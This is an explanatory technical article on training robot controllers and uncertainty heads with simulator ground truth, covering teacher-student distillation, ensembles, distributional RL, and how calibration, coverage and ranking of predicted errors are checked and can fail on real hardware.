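# Training a robot's uncertainty estimates on simulator ground truth, and whether they hold on real hardware

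## What the simulator knows and the robot does not

Engineers often train the controllers of walking robots and robot hands in a physics simulator, then run the finished network on a real machine. Training in a simulator is fast, and falls do no damage. The simulator also computes the complete state of its world, so researchers can compare the controller's internal estimates with the true values during training. Some researchers use that comparison to train an extra output, called an uncertainty head, which predicts how large the error of the main estimate is likely to be. The true values are not available on the physical robot, so anyone who relies on the predicted error there needs other grounds for trusting it.

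When a four-legged robot stands on a box, the top of the box can block its body-mounted depth cameras from seeing the floor just past the edge. This leaves a gap in the robot's elevation map, a grid of ground heights built from depth measurements. A simulator running a copy of the scene stores the height of every point in that gap, while the robot can only guess. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal and reported that it handles such gaps at a narrow cliff by treating the surface as continuous, so the robot might step off and fall. Brunner, Miki and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Risk-Averse Locomotion Policy from Uncertainty Estimates*, later put an ANYmal on a box of this kind to test a remedy.

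### State, observation and belief

Researchers usually model the robot's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. At time $t$ the world has a state $s_t$, which covers everything that affects what happens next, including the terrain, the friction under each foot, and the robot's own motion. The robot receives an observation $o_t$, such as joint angles and an incomplete height map. The policy, a trained function from observations to actions, outputs an action, the state changes, and during training the robot receives a reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. If $o_t = s_t$, the policy needs only the latest observation. When part of the state is hidden, the history $o_0, \dots, o_t$ matters too, because an earlier glimpse or stumble can carry information that the current observation lacks.

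A belief is what the robot can infer about the hidden part from that history. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) uses the strict definition, in which a belief is a probability distribution over hidden states that changes with each new action and observation. At the edge of the box, the belief might assign 80% to "the floor continues" and 20% to "there is a drop". The paper measures the remaining uncertainty as one minus the probability of the most likely state, averaged over the situations that a policy encounters. For this one situation, the value is 0.2.

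Trained controllers rarely hold a belief in that form. In the controller that Miki and colleagues built, a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) compresses the history into a list of numbers, and a decoder can turn the list back into terrain heights. The list responds to evidence. When the robot walked up to a foam block that looked solid, the decoded terrain stayed at the height of the block until a foot sank in, then dropped and stayed down after the foot lifted off. But the decoder gives a single height for each point, whether the point was well measured or lies inside the gap, so it can't represent the 20% chance of a drop. Miki and colleagues describe their policy as using uncertainty only implicitly.

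### Privileged information

Privileged information is data that the simulator can read out during training but the deployed robot cannot measure. NVIDIA's *Leveraging Privileged Information*, a lesson in its robotics course, gives ground friction and exact object poses as examples. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024) treats even the robot's own velocity and acceleration as privileged, along with terrain properties and noise-free height readings. The deployed robot in that study used joint encoders, a terrain map and the raw output of an inertial sensor, which registers acceleration and rotation.

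The term "privileged information" comes from general machine learning. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, proposed that a teacher should give a learning program explanations and comments along with the examples. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, formalized the idea by replacing the usual training pairs $(x, y)$ with triplets $(x, x^*, y)$, where $x^*$ is available only in training. If $x$ is a biopsy image and $y$ is the diagnosis, $x^*$ could be the pathologist's written report, but the trained classifier has to work from the image alone.

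Their method already used privileged information to estimate the size of errors. A support vector machine, the type of classifier they extended, draws a boundary between two classes and assigns each training example a "slack", the amount by which that example violates the boundary's safety margin. Normally the algorithm has to work out the slacks and the boundary together. Vapnik and Izmailov show that if a teacher could supply the slacks, the bound on the classifier's excess error would shrink as $1/\ell$ with $\ell$ examples, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. In their illustration, this reduces the number of examples needed from 100,000 to 320. No real teacher has the slacks, so the method fits a function that predicts them from the privileged information $x^*$. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, therefore interpret the privileged features as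 a way to estimate the loss that the best classifier would incur on each training example.

A robot's uncertainty head has the same target as the slack function, but its input is the robot's ordinary observations. It uses the privileged value only as a label, so it can keep running on the real robot. The slack function takes $x^*$ as input, so nobody can evaluate it after training.

### Teacher and student

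The most common way of using privileged information in robotics is to train two policies in turn. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) did this for simulated driving in *Learning by cheating*. The first network, the teacher, received a map with the true positions of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. The second, the student, received a camera image and learned to imitate the teacher. This separates learning to act from learning to see. The teacher can also supply the right action in any situation the student gets into, including situations no recorded drive contains. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) applied the method to the four-legged robot ANYmal in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*. They had tried training directly on the robot's own sensor signals, but the reward signal was too sparse and the network did not learn to walk in a reasonable time.

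Miki and colleagues' version runs as follows.

1. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for reward. Its inputs include noise-free terrain heights around each foot, contact forces, friction and the pushes that the simulator applies to the body.
2. The student practises on the same simulated terrain without the privileged inputs and with corrupted heights. In 60% of episodes the corruption resembles a normal map. In 30% it adds large offsets, as when the map drifts, and in 10% the noise is so strong that the heights carry no information.
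3. Two losses train the student. One is the squared distance between its action and the teacher's action in the same state. The other is the squared distance between the true terrain and privileged values and the student's reconstruction of them. The student does the walking while the data accumulates, so it also meets the consequences of its own mistakes.
4. The student goes onto the robot with no further training.

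The result walked a 2.2 km mountain loop without a fall.

NVIDIA's lesson describes a one-stage alternative. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic is used only during training, so it can take privileged inputs that the policy never receives.

### Estimating the hidden state directly

A student's belief is hard to inspect because its numbers have no assigned meaning. In *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022) instead used a small network to estimate named physical quantities. Their robot was the Mini Cheetah, a light quadruped with an inertial sensor and joint encoders but no camera. The network takes those sensor readings and a short history of joint motion, and outputs the body's linear velocity, each foot's height above the ground and the probability that each foot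 is in contact. The policy receives these outputs together with the raw observation.

The simulator supplies the true velocity, foot heights and contacts, and training reduces the estimator's mean squared error against them. The estimator and the policy both update after each batch of simulated walking, so the policy learns while relying on imperfect estimates. For comparison, Ji and colleagues also trained a policy on true states first and fitted an estimator to it afterwards. In simulation, the forward-velocity error was 0.024 m/s with concurrent training and 0.06 m/s with sequential training. They hypothesize that a policy trained alongside its estimator learns to avoid states where the estimator is inaccurate.

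That is a form of caution, but it does not rely on an explicit confidence estimate. The network outputs a probability of ground contact, but it gives velocity and foot height as single values with no measure of uncertainty. The reason is the loss. For a true velocity $v$, the function of the observation $o$ that minimizes the expected squared error $\mathbb{E}[(v-\hat v)^2]$ is the average $\hat v(o) = \mathbb{E}[v \mid o]$. The spread of $v$ around that average adds error that no estimate can remove, and the network has no output for reporting that spread. When a foot slips and the sensor readings fit a wide range of speeds, the policy still receives a single speed, as it does on firm ground.

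### Why the student is overconfident

Imitation has a related defect, and it affects actions as well as estimates. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that a student which imitates as well as its observations allow ends up with the teacher's average behaviour over everything it cannot distinguish:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\right],$$

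where $f$ maps the full state $S$ to what the student observes. Suppose that in 95 of 100 training cases the gap in the map hides continuous floor and in 5 it hides a drop. The teacher sees through the gap. It takes a full stride 95 times and stops 5 times. A student trained on squared error learns 95% of a stride, and it takes that stride at every gap, including those above a drop.

The more serious loss is that the teacher never performs some useful actions. Weihs and colleagues give an example with four doors. Three are unlocked, with a reward of 2 behind one and a penalty of 2 behind each of the others. The fourth pays 1 for certain, but opening it requires working out a long code. The teacher knows where the prize is and always opens that door. The student cannot tell the three unlocked doors apart, so it opens one at random and averages $-2/3$, because the teacher never demonstrates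 the safe choice. For the robot on the box, the missing actions are slowing down, feeling for the ground with a foot or turning to look, which a teacher with perfect terrain data does not need. According to Brunner and colleagues, the student is overconfident because it imitates a teacher that acts confidently on ground truth, and it does not change its behaviour when noise overwhelms its own terrain readings.

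More training data or a larger network would not remove this shortfall. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, call it irreducible because if two states look identical to the student and the teacher acts differently in them, no policy based on the student's observations can match both actions. They train the teacher on a representation restricted to what the student can also recover from its sensors. *Walk the PLANC* (2026), a study of humanoid walking on narrow footholds, uses the more common remedy, in which the student first imitates the teacher and then continues with reinforcement learning under its own limited observations. Weihs and colleagues warn that this second phase can fail when the safe behaviour is hard to find by chance, as a long door code is. Stopping at an edge is far easier to find by chance.

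How much the defect matters depends on the task. In simulated locomotion, Song and colleagues found that imitation became less competitive with plain reinforcement learning as they added noise to the motors. When the dynamics are predictable, the history usually determines the state, leaving little uncertainty for the student to overlook. The mountain hike also shows that an overconfident student can get far when a wrong guess about the ground only makes the robot stumble, whereas a wrong guess at the edge of a box makes it fall.

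### The gap between simulator and robot

Everything so far would hold even if the simulator were perfect. The sim-to-real gap is the set of differences between the simulator and the physical robot that change how a trained network performs. For example, Ji and colleagues found that their estimator registered foot contacts 0.04 seconds late on the real Mini Cheetah, and they attribute the delay partly to flex in the drive chain and the rubber feet.

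The standard countermeasure is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics, noise and appearance during training so that the real world resembles one more variation. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues say the aim is to cover the conditions of physical deployment without modeling them precisely. Ji and colleagues varied the friction of the knee motors from 0.1 to 0.7 N·m, a range that includes the measured value of 0.5, and the ground friction coefficient from 0.4 to 1.0. Without randomization, their controller shook on the real robot. Randomization also adds hidden quantities whose exact values are available in the simulator. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) follows an earlier locomotion method in treating these values as privileged information, which the teacher receives and the student infers from its recent observations.

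A robot can keep its footing on real hardware even when its estimates are less accurate than they were in simulation, so good behaviour is weak evidence that the estimates are right. Ji and colleagues' robot ran at 3.54 m/s on a plate with a friction coefficient of 0.22, well below the training range. Their estimator's velocity errors were about 0.02 m/s in simulation and between 0.08 and 0.12 m/s in the hardware tests. The comparison is rough because the simulated test measured steady walking, while the hardware test measured one-second bursts from a standstill.

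An uncertainty head depends on the simulator even more directly than the estimate it accompanies. In training, the simulator subtracts the estimated height from the true height, and the difference is the label that shows whether the predicted error was too small or too large. The real robot doesn't have the true height, so nobody can compute this label there, but the head still predicts errors. Those predictions may be good enough to make the robot stop at the edge of the box and still be wrong by a factor of three about how far off the height estimate is. Training in a simulator therefore leaves open whether the predicted errors match the real ones, and how anyone could check without the true height.

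## Which uncertainty is estimated, and what calibration means

Roboticists use the phrase "the policy's uncertainty" for at least four quantities, and only one of them is the likely error in the robot's belief. In the earlier example, the robot on the box has a gap in its height map just past the edge. An engineer could estimate how many centimetres the floor height is likely to be off, train five policies and measure how much their next actions differ, predict how widely the total future reward varies between attempts, or predict the chance of a fall. These measures need not agree. A robot with a perfect height map can still slip on ice and fall. If the robot on the box walks away from the edge, its chance of a fall drops to almost zero, but its height estimate for the gap stays poor.

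The quantities also need different training labels, and only the error of the belief requires the hidden state itself.

| Quantity | Training label | Who can supply the label |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error of the belief | True height, pose or velocity, compared with the estimate | The simulator, or extra measuring equipment around a real robot |
| Disagreement among policies | None | Nobody needs to |
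| Spread of future reward | Rewards collected after each state | The simulator, or a real robot that can compute its own reward |
| Probability of failure | Whether the attempt failed | The simulator, or anyone who records failures on a real robot |

### Disagreement among policies

Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, trained ensembles of policies in simulation, an ensemble being several networks that learn the same task separately. One task was driving a wheeled robot to a goal, and the other was reaching with an arm. For each action, policy $m$ outputs a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. The method merges the $M$ policies into a single Gaussian with mean $\mu_\pi$ and variance

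$$\sigma_\pi^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m^2 - \mu_\pi^2\right).$$

The bracketed expression measures how much the policies' preferred actions differ. The first term is the random variation that each policy keeps for exploration, so the total stays above zero even when the preferred actions are identical.

The robot also carries a hand-written controller, which is reliable but clumsy. Its action has mean $\mu_\psi$ and variance $\sigma_\psi^2$, and the robot executes a compromise centred on

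$$\mu = \frac{\sigma_\psi^2\,\mu_\pi + \sigma_\pi^2\,\mu_\psi}{\sigma_\pi^2 + \sigma_\psi^2}.$$

If the ensemble's variance is four times the controller's, the controller's action gets 80% of the weight. In a cluttered office, a single learned policy collided on both test courses. The hand-written controller finished them in 274 and 277 seconds, and the ensemble and controller combined took 135 and 117 seconds. The ensemble's variance was high in the area where the single policy had crashed, and the controller did most of the steering there.

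This worked without any labels for the hidden state, but the variance can't be checked against a single true value, as it can for a height estimate, because a task can have many equally good actions. On the real arm, the ensemble's variance was high at the start of reaches to familiar goals, because the arm could take several good paths, and it fell once the arm began to move. The balance between the two controllers also depends on a minimum $\sigma_\psi$ that the user picks by hand. The office runs are therefore evidence of sensible behaviour, but they can't show whether the predicted uncertainty is too small, because the method doesn't express it in centimetres.

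### Spread of future reward

An ordinary critic estimates the average future reward. In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic estimates the whole distribution. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to ANYmal. Their critic outputs $N$ possible returns $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, from low to high, each with probability $1/N$. A risk parameter $\beta$ then sets the weights in

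$$V_\beta(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k(\beta)\,\theta_k(s).$$

Equal weights give the ordinary average, and a cautious setting puts more weight on the low returns. Suppose jumping at a step leads to four equally likely returns of 10, 10, 10 and −20, while stopping always returns 2. The average for jumping is 2.5, so a neutral policy jumps. The average of the worst half is −5, so a policy trained to maximize that average stops. Schneider and colleagues feed the caution setting $\beta$ to the policy as an input, so an operator can change it during a run.

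They then commanded the real robot to walk up steps of 27 and 41 cm. At 41 cm, the cautious setting refused in 86% of trials, while the neutral and risk-seeking settings always tried and never succeeded. At 27 cm, the risk-seeking setting succeeded in 62.5% of trials, the cautious one in 25% and the neutral one in 12.5%. The refusals at 41 cm are the clearer result, because each setting had only seven or eight trials per step and the cautious and neutral settings differed by a single success at 27 cm. The experiment supports the claim that the risk setting changes the robot's behaviour, but it doesn't show how well the predicted distribution of returns matches the true one, which Schneider and colleagues leave to future work.

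In that system the spread shapes the policy during training. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (Shi, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the spread while the robot walks, switching to a more cautious policy when the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted return is large. Training uses no privileged information, since the critic learns from rewards. A wide spread can come from terrain that the robot can't see or from a push that hasn't happened yet, and the spread alone doesn't show which.

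### Probability of failure

Roth, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation*, trained a network that takes a height scan, the recent motion of an ANYmal robot and a planned sequence of velocity commands. It predicts where the robot will be over the next five seconds and the risk that the attempt ends in failure, such as a collision. The label for the risk is whether the failure happened. The simulator mainly contributes examples of crashes, because the recordings from the real robot cover only safe paths.

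A policy's confidence in its own actions can be a poor substitute for this probability, because it may not indicate whether the task will succeed. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to each action it selects. The test measured how often a failed attempt received lower confidence than a successful one, where 50% is chance. In simulation the original model scored 45%, so low confidence was not a useful warning of failure. After Godwin retrained the model on successful and failed attempts, the score rose to 73%, while task success fell from 58% to 55%.

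### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

The expected error of a belief has two sources. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric, comes from noisy or missing observations, and more training data would not remove it. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic, comes from limited training and shrinks with more data. Suppose 5% of the gaps in the map hide a 40 cm drop and the rest hide level floor. A network trained on 100 gaps can estimate the 5% only to within about 2 percentage points, while one trained on 10,000 gaps can estimate it to within about 0.2 points. This margin is model uncertainty. The best single guess for the height is 2 cm below level, and the true heights scatter around it with a standard deviation of 8.7 cm. This scatter is data uncertainty, because training on more gaps would not reduce it.

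But uncertainty caused by occlusion disappears if the robot looks over the edge. Researchers disagree about how to classify such cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) counts occlusion as irreducible data uncertainty. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) classifies it as reducible, because a pedestrian either is or isn't behind the parked vehicle, and another observation could settle it. The two papers hold different parts of the setting fixed. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that the categories depend on the setting, and that changing it can turn one type of uncertainty into the other.

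*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) makes this precise with a small example. A hidden fair coin determines the label at location 1. All the training data come from location 0, where the labels are coin flips independent of the hidden coin. Only a sample from location 1 reveals the hidden coin, and one is enough. Young therefore asks which new data someone is allowed to collect, and distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: the kind that more of the same data removes, the kind that only data from elsewhere removes, and the kind that would remain even if the hidden quantity were known. The unseen floor is the second kind, because resolving it takes a look into this gap from another angle, rather than photographs of more gaps from the same angle. For an uncertainty head limited to the present view, this uncertainty behaves as data uncertainty.

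The classification matters for the choice of method. Five networks each trained on 10,000 gaps will all predict a floor about 2 cm below level. Because their disagreement is close to zero, an engineer who used it as a warning would let the robot walk off the box. Young proves more generally that when training drives every network to the same correct prediction, ensemble disagreement goes to zero while the uncertainty about the hidden quantity does not change. Another look can remove that uncertainty, however, so a policy can act to reduce it. *Uncertainty-Aware Non-Prehensile Manipulation with Mobile Manipulators under Object-Induced Occlusion* (2026) trains a robot to push large objects that block its view. The robot's collision predictions vary widely when it pushes towards hidden areas and little when it pushes towards visible ones. Including that variance in the training objective encourages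 pushes that open up the view.

### Calibration, coverage, sharpness and ranking

For case $i$, let the true height be $y_i$, the estimate $\hat y_i$, the error $e_i = y_i - \hat y_i$ and the predicted standard deviation of the error $\sigma_i$. Calibration is agreement between the predicted uncertainty and the errors that occur. In the version that *Meta-learning using privileged information for dynamics* (2021) gives, a 90% interval should contain the true value about 90% of the time. The share that actually falls inside is the coverage. For intervals from $\ell_i$ to $u_i$ and $n$ cases,

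$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\ell_i \le y_i \le u_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the true value is inside and 0 otherwise. If the errors are Gaussian, the 90% interval runs from $\hat y_i - 1.645\,\sigma_i$ to $\hat y_i + 1.645\,\sigma_i$.

A second check needs no intervals. Divide each squared error by its predicted variance and take the mean:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

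The target is 1, as *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) explains, and a larger value means the errors are larger than predicted. Roboticists have long used the same quantity, called normalized estimation error squared, to test the filters that track a robot's position. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) gives the multidimensional form, which replaces $\sigma_i^2$ with a covariance matrix and divides the result by the number of dimensions. The calculation requires the true state, so it is convenient to do in a simulator. *CoCo-InEKF* (2026), for instance, tests a filter with learned contact uncertainties on 100 simulated dance motions.

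A small example shows what these checks miss. Suppose a height estimator's errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 cm in half of all cases, say on open ground, and 7 cm in the other half, near edges. The average squared error is $(1 + 49)/2 = 25$ cm². Uncertainty estimator A always outputs the square root of this, 5 cm. Estimator B outputs the correct value for each case, 1 cm or 7 cm. The last column shows the results for B with all its outputs halved.

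| | A | B | B halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted standard deviation | 5 cm always | 1 or 7 cm | 0.5 or 3.5 cm |
| Mean of squared error over predicted variance | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 88% | 90% | 59% |
| Mean width of 90% intervals | 16.4 cm | 13.2 cm | 6.6 cm |
| Mean absolute error after discarding the half with the highest predicted uncertainty | 3.2 cm | 0.8 cm | 0.8 cm |

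A passes the normalized test, since $(1/25 + 49/25)/2 = 1$, and its coverage is only slightly low. It also passes a stricter test from *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which compares the predicted variance with the mean squared error among all cases that received the same prediction. A predicts a variance of 25 for every case, and the mean squared error over all cases is also 25. But because A's prediction is the same for every case, it gives no information about which cases are bad.

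Sharpness is the narrowness of the predicted distributions. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose aiming for the sharpest predictions that are still calibrated. Calibration comes first because anyone can make predictions sharper by narrowing them, without looking at any true values. B halved has the narrowest intervals in the table, but four in ten true heights fall outside them. Which predictions count as sharper can also depend on the measure. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) lists both mean interval width and mean variance. B's intervals are narrower than A's on average, but both have a mean variance of 25.

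The remaining property is ranking, which is whether cases with higher predicted uncertainty have larger errors. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) measures it by discarding the most uncertain cases first and tracking how the average error of the rest changes, as in the last row of the table. Discarding half of the cases by B's predictions removes all the bad ones. A gives no order, so the engineer can only discard cases at random, which leaves the average error unchanged. Another common measure is the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and error. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) points out that this measure ignores the scale of the predictions. Halving B's outputs therefore doesn't change the correlation.

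Rescaling the predicted variances can repair only one of the two faults. According to *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026), multiplying all predicted variances by a constant $c$ divides the normalized squared error by $c$, so some constant always brings that error to its target. If B's standard deviations have been halved, a constant of 4 restores B exactly, but no constant turns A into B.

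### Which uses need the right scale

Some uses need only the ranking of cases by uncertainty. If a robot may ask a human for help in 10% of cases, it should ask in the 10% with the highest predicted uncertainty, and halving B doesn't change which cases those are. A rule that slows the robot down on the least certain parts of a route also needs only the ranking. A trained policy that receives the uncertainty as an input needs more than the ranking, but the values don't have to be correct in centimetres. The policy has adapted to the values it received in simulation, so the same situation must produce roughly the same value on the robot.

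Sensor fusion needs uncertainty estimates with the correct scale. Suppose that the map and a foot contact give two independent estimates of the same height, each with an error of 4 cm. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance, as in the formula for combining controllers, gives them equal weight and reduces the error to 2.8 cm. If the uncertainty head instead outputs 2 cm for the map, the map gets 80% of the weight. The combined error is then 3.3 cm, but the formula gives 1.8 cm, and the next calculation uses that overconfident value. In *Exploiting Symmetries to Design EKFs with Consistency Properties for Navigation and SLAM* (2019), filters with more consistent uncertainty also estimated the robot's position more accurately over 1,000 simulated runs.

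Collision probabilities are even more sensitive, because they depend on the tail of the distribution. If a planner expects 10 cm of clearance and the error has a standard deviation of 7 cm, the chance of contact is about 8%. With B's halved value of 3.5 cm, the planner computes 0.2%.

A threshold fixed in advance can fail completely. Suppose an engineer makes the robot stop whenever the predicted standard deviation exceeds 5 cm. With B, the robot stops in every bad case. With B halved, the highest output is 3.5 cm, so the robot never stops. Choosing the threshold from values logged on the robot would avoid this. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) similarly argue that a risk level chosen in advance will probably be too bold or too timid, because nobody knows the deployment environment beforehand. They trained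 several policies with different levels of caution and let a Unitree Go2, a small quadruped, choose among them during deployment based on the reward it collected. It settled on the best one within two minutes.

### Calibrated for which situations

All of these figures are averages over a set of cases, so a different set can give a different result. In the example, A's normalized squared error is 0.04 on open ground and 1.96 near edges, which averages to 1 only because each kind of case makes up half of the total. If the robot works only near edges, A's normalized squared error is 1.96 and the coverage of its 90% intervals drops to 76%, even though the estimator has not changed. B stays calibrated there because it is calibrated for each kind of case separately. But if the real camera produces errors of 14 cm near edges where the simulated one produced 7 cm, B is miscalibrated there too, with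 a normalized squared error of 4.

Testing subsets separately can expose an estimator like A. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* recommends checking coverage within subsets for this reason, but warns that a poorly calibrated estimator can pass the test when the subsets are small. For a walking robot, the natural subsets to test are rare and dangerous situations, such as drops, which have the fewest test cases.

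Predicted failure probabilities depend on the mix of cases in the same way. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call a robot calibrated if it succeeds in 80% of the attempts to which it assigns 80% confidence, and they define calibration error as an average over the tasks the robot faces. Roth and colleagues' collision predictor shows how much a change of setting can matter, although they measured correct warnings, not calibration. On simulated terrain with stairs and ramps, 84% of its warnings were correct and it caught 87% of the failures. On flat ground, where failures were rare, 13% of its warnings were correct and it caught 10% of the failures. Roth and colleagues suspect that simulation glitches, which no sensor reading could have predicted, caused the few failures there.

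The policy also affects the mix of cases. A robot that becomes more cautious keeps away from edges, so fewer of its height estimates are made near them, where A's output is too small. If edges drop from half of the cases to a tenth, A's normalized squared error falls from 1 to 0.23. A then overstates the errors on average, although it still understates them near edges.

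## How ground truth trains an estimate of error

An uncertainty head can learn with only the difference between the estimate and the true value as its label, without examples of correct uncertainties. Each difference gives the size of one error, but the head has to predict how large errors usually are after similar observations. The standard method uses the training loss to learn this usual size from the individual errors.

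1. Run one or more policies in the simulator and store the true state at every time step.
2. Pass the stored states through a sensor model, a program that imitates the robot's sensors by adding noise and hiding whatever the camera could not see. This gives pairs of an observation $o$ and a true value $y$.
3. Feed $o$, usually together with earlier observations, to a network with two outputs for each quantity: an estimate $\hat y$ and the logarithm of the predicted error variance, $s = \log \sigma^2$.
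4. Compare $\hat y$ with the stored $y$, and compute a loss from the error and $s$.
5. Change the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss, which updates both outputs, and repeat with the next batch.

*Learning Visuotactile Estimation and Control for Non-prehensile Manipulation under Occlusions* (Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar, 2024) follows these steps for a robot arm pushing a box that is often hidden from its camera. Brunner and colleagues used the same loss for ANYmal's terrain estimate.

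### The loss and its minimum

For an error $e = y - \hat y$ and a predicted variance $\sigma^2$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{e^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2\right).$$

Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood of the true value under a Gaussian with mean $\hat y$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A small $\sigma^2$ heavily penalizes any error, and a large one raises the loss even when the estimate is perfect. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, point out that the network can therefore learn the variance without "uncertainty labels".

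To see which variance it learns, hold the estimate $\hat y$ fixed, write $v$ for $\sigma^2$, and average the loss over all training cases that share the observation $o$:

$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid o] = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^2 \mid o]}{v} + \log v\right), \qquad \frac{d}{dv}\,\mathbb{E}[L \mid o] = \frac{v - \mathbb{E}[e^2 \mid o]}{2v^2}.$$

The derivative is negative when $v$ is below the expected squared error and positive when it is above, so the only minimum is at $v = \mathbb{E}[e^2 \mid o]$. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) gives the same derivative for a single example, with $e^2$ in place of its average. At a predicted variance of 25 cm², a 10 cm error raises the variance and a 2 cm error lowers it. Over many cases, the variance settles at the value where these increases and decreases cancel.

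The expected squared error includes the network's own mistakes as well as the scatter of the true values:

$$\mathbb{E}[e^2 \mid o] = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid o) + \left(\mathbb{E}[y \mid o] - \hat y\right)^2.$$

In the earlier example, where 5% of the gaps hide a 40 cm drop, the best estimate is 2 cm below level and the variance around it is 76 cm². If the network's estimate were stuck at level, the best variance would be 80 cm², because the head would have to account for the 2 cm error too. This larger variance is suitable if the robot uses it only to judge how wrong its estimate is likely to be.

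The loss also penalizes underestimating the standard deviation more than overestimating it. Predicting half the correct value raises the expected loss by 0.81, while predicting double raises it by only 0.32. When the network can't get the value exactly right, training therefore pushes it towards larger estimates.

### Why the network outputs a logarithm

A variance must be positive, but the last layer of a network can output any number. With $s = \log\sigma^2$, the loss becomes

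$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(e^2 \exp(-s) + s\right).$$

Every value of $s$ now gives a valid variance, and as Kendall and Gal note, the computation never divides by zero. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) instead uses a function that turns any number into a positive one, and adds a small minimum variance.

The derivative with respect to $s$ is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - e^2/\sigma^2)$. It depends only on the ratio of the error to its predicted size, so an error of twice $\sigma$ gives the same derivative whether $\sigma$ is 1 cm or 10 cm. Most networks can add a constant to all their values of $s$, and at the best constant the derivative must average to zero over the training cases, which makes the mean of $e^2/\sigma^2$ exactly 1. This mean is the normalized squared error from the previous section, so a head's score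 of 1 on its training data shows little more than that the training converged.

### What a diagonal covariance leaves out

A robot usually estimates several quantities at once. The errors then form a vector $\mathbf{e}$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ replaces the single variance:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{e}^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{e} + \log |\Sigma|\right).$$

The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each error, and the other entries describe how the errors vary together. For 100 terrain heights, the full matrix has 5,050 distinct entries, 100 of them on the diagonal. Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues keep only the diagonal to reduce the number of outputs. Their network describes the box's orientation by the sine and cosine of one angle. The errors in these two values are tightly linked, but a diagonal matrix can't represent that link.

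For terrain, the omission can matter a lot. Suppose each height has an error of 5 cm, mostly because the whole map has drifted up or down, so that the errors at any two points have a correlation of 0.9. The height difference between two neighbouring points then has an error of 2.2 cm, but calculating it from the diagonal alone gives 7.1 cm. The average of all 100 heights has an error of 4.7 cm, but the diagonal gives 0.5 cm. Using only the diagonal therefore greatly overestimates the error in step heights and greatly underestimates the error in the general level of the ground, even though each of the 100 variances is correct.

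### The right variance with the wrong shape

A correct variance can still give wrong intervals for a single height if the errors don't follow the assumed Gaussian shape. Suppose that after one kind of observation the error is 2 cm half the time and 10 cm half the time, in either direction. The best variance is $(4 + 100)/2 = 52$ cm², which is a standard deviation of 7.2 cm. An interval of one standard deviation on either side of the estimate contains all the 2 cm errors and none of the 10 cm ones, so it covers 50% of cases, compared with 68% for a Gaussian. The nominal 90% interval extends 11.9 cm each way and covers every case. Rescaling the variance can't fix this, because any interval centred on the estimate covers 0%, 50% or 100% of these cases.

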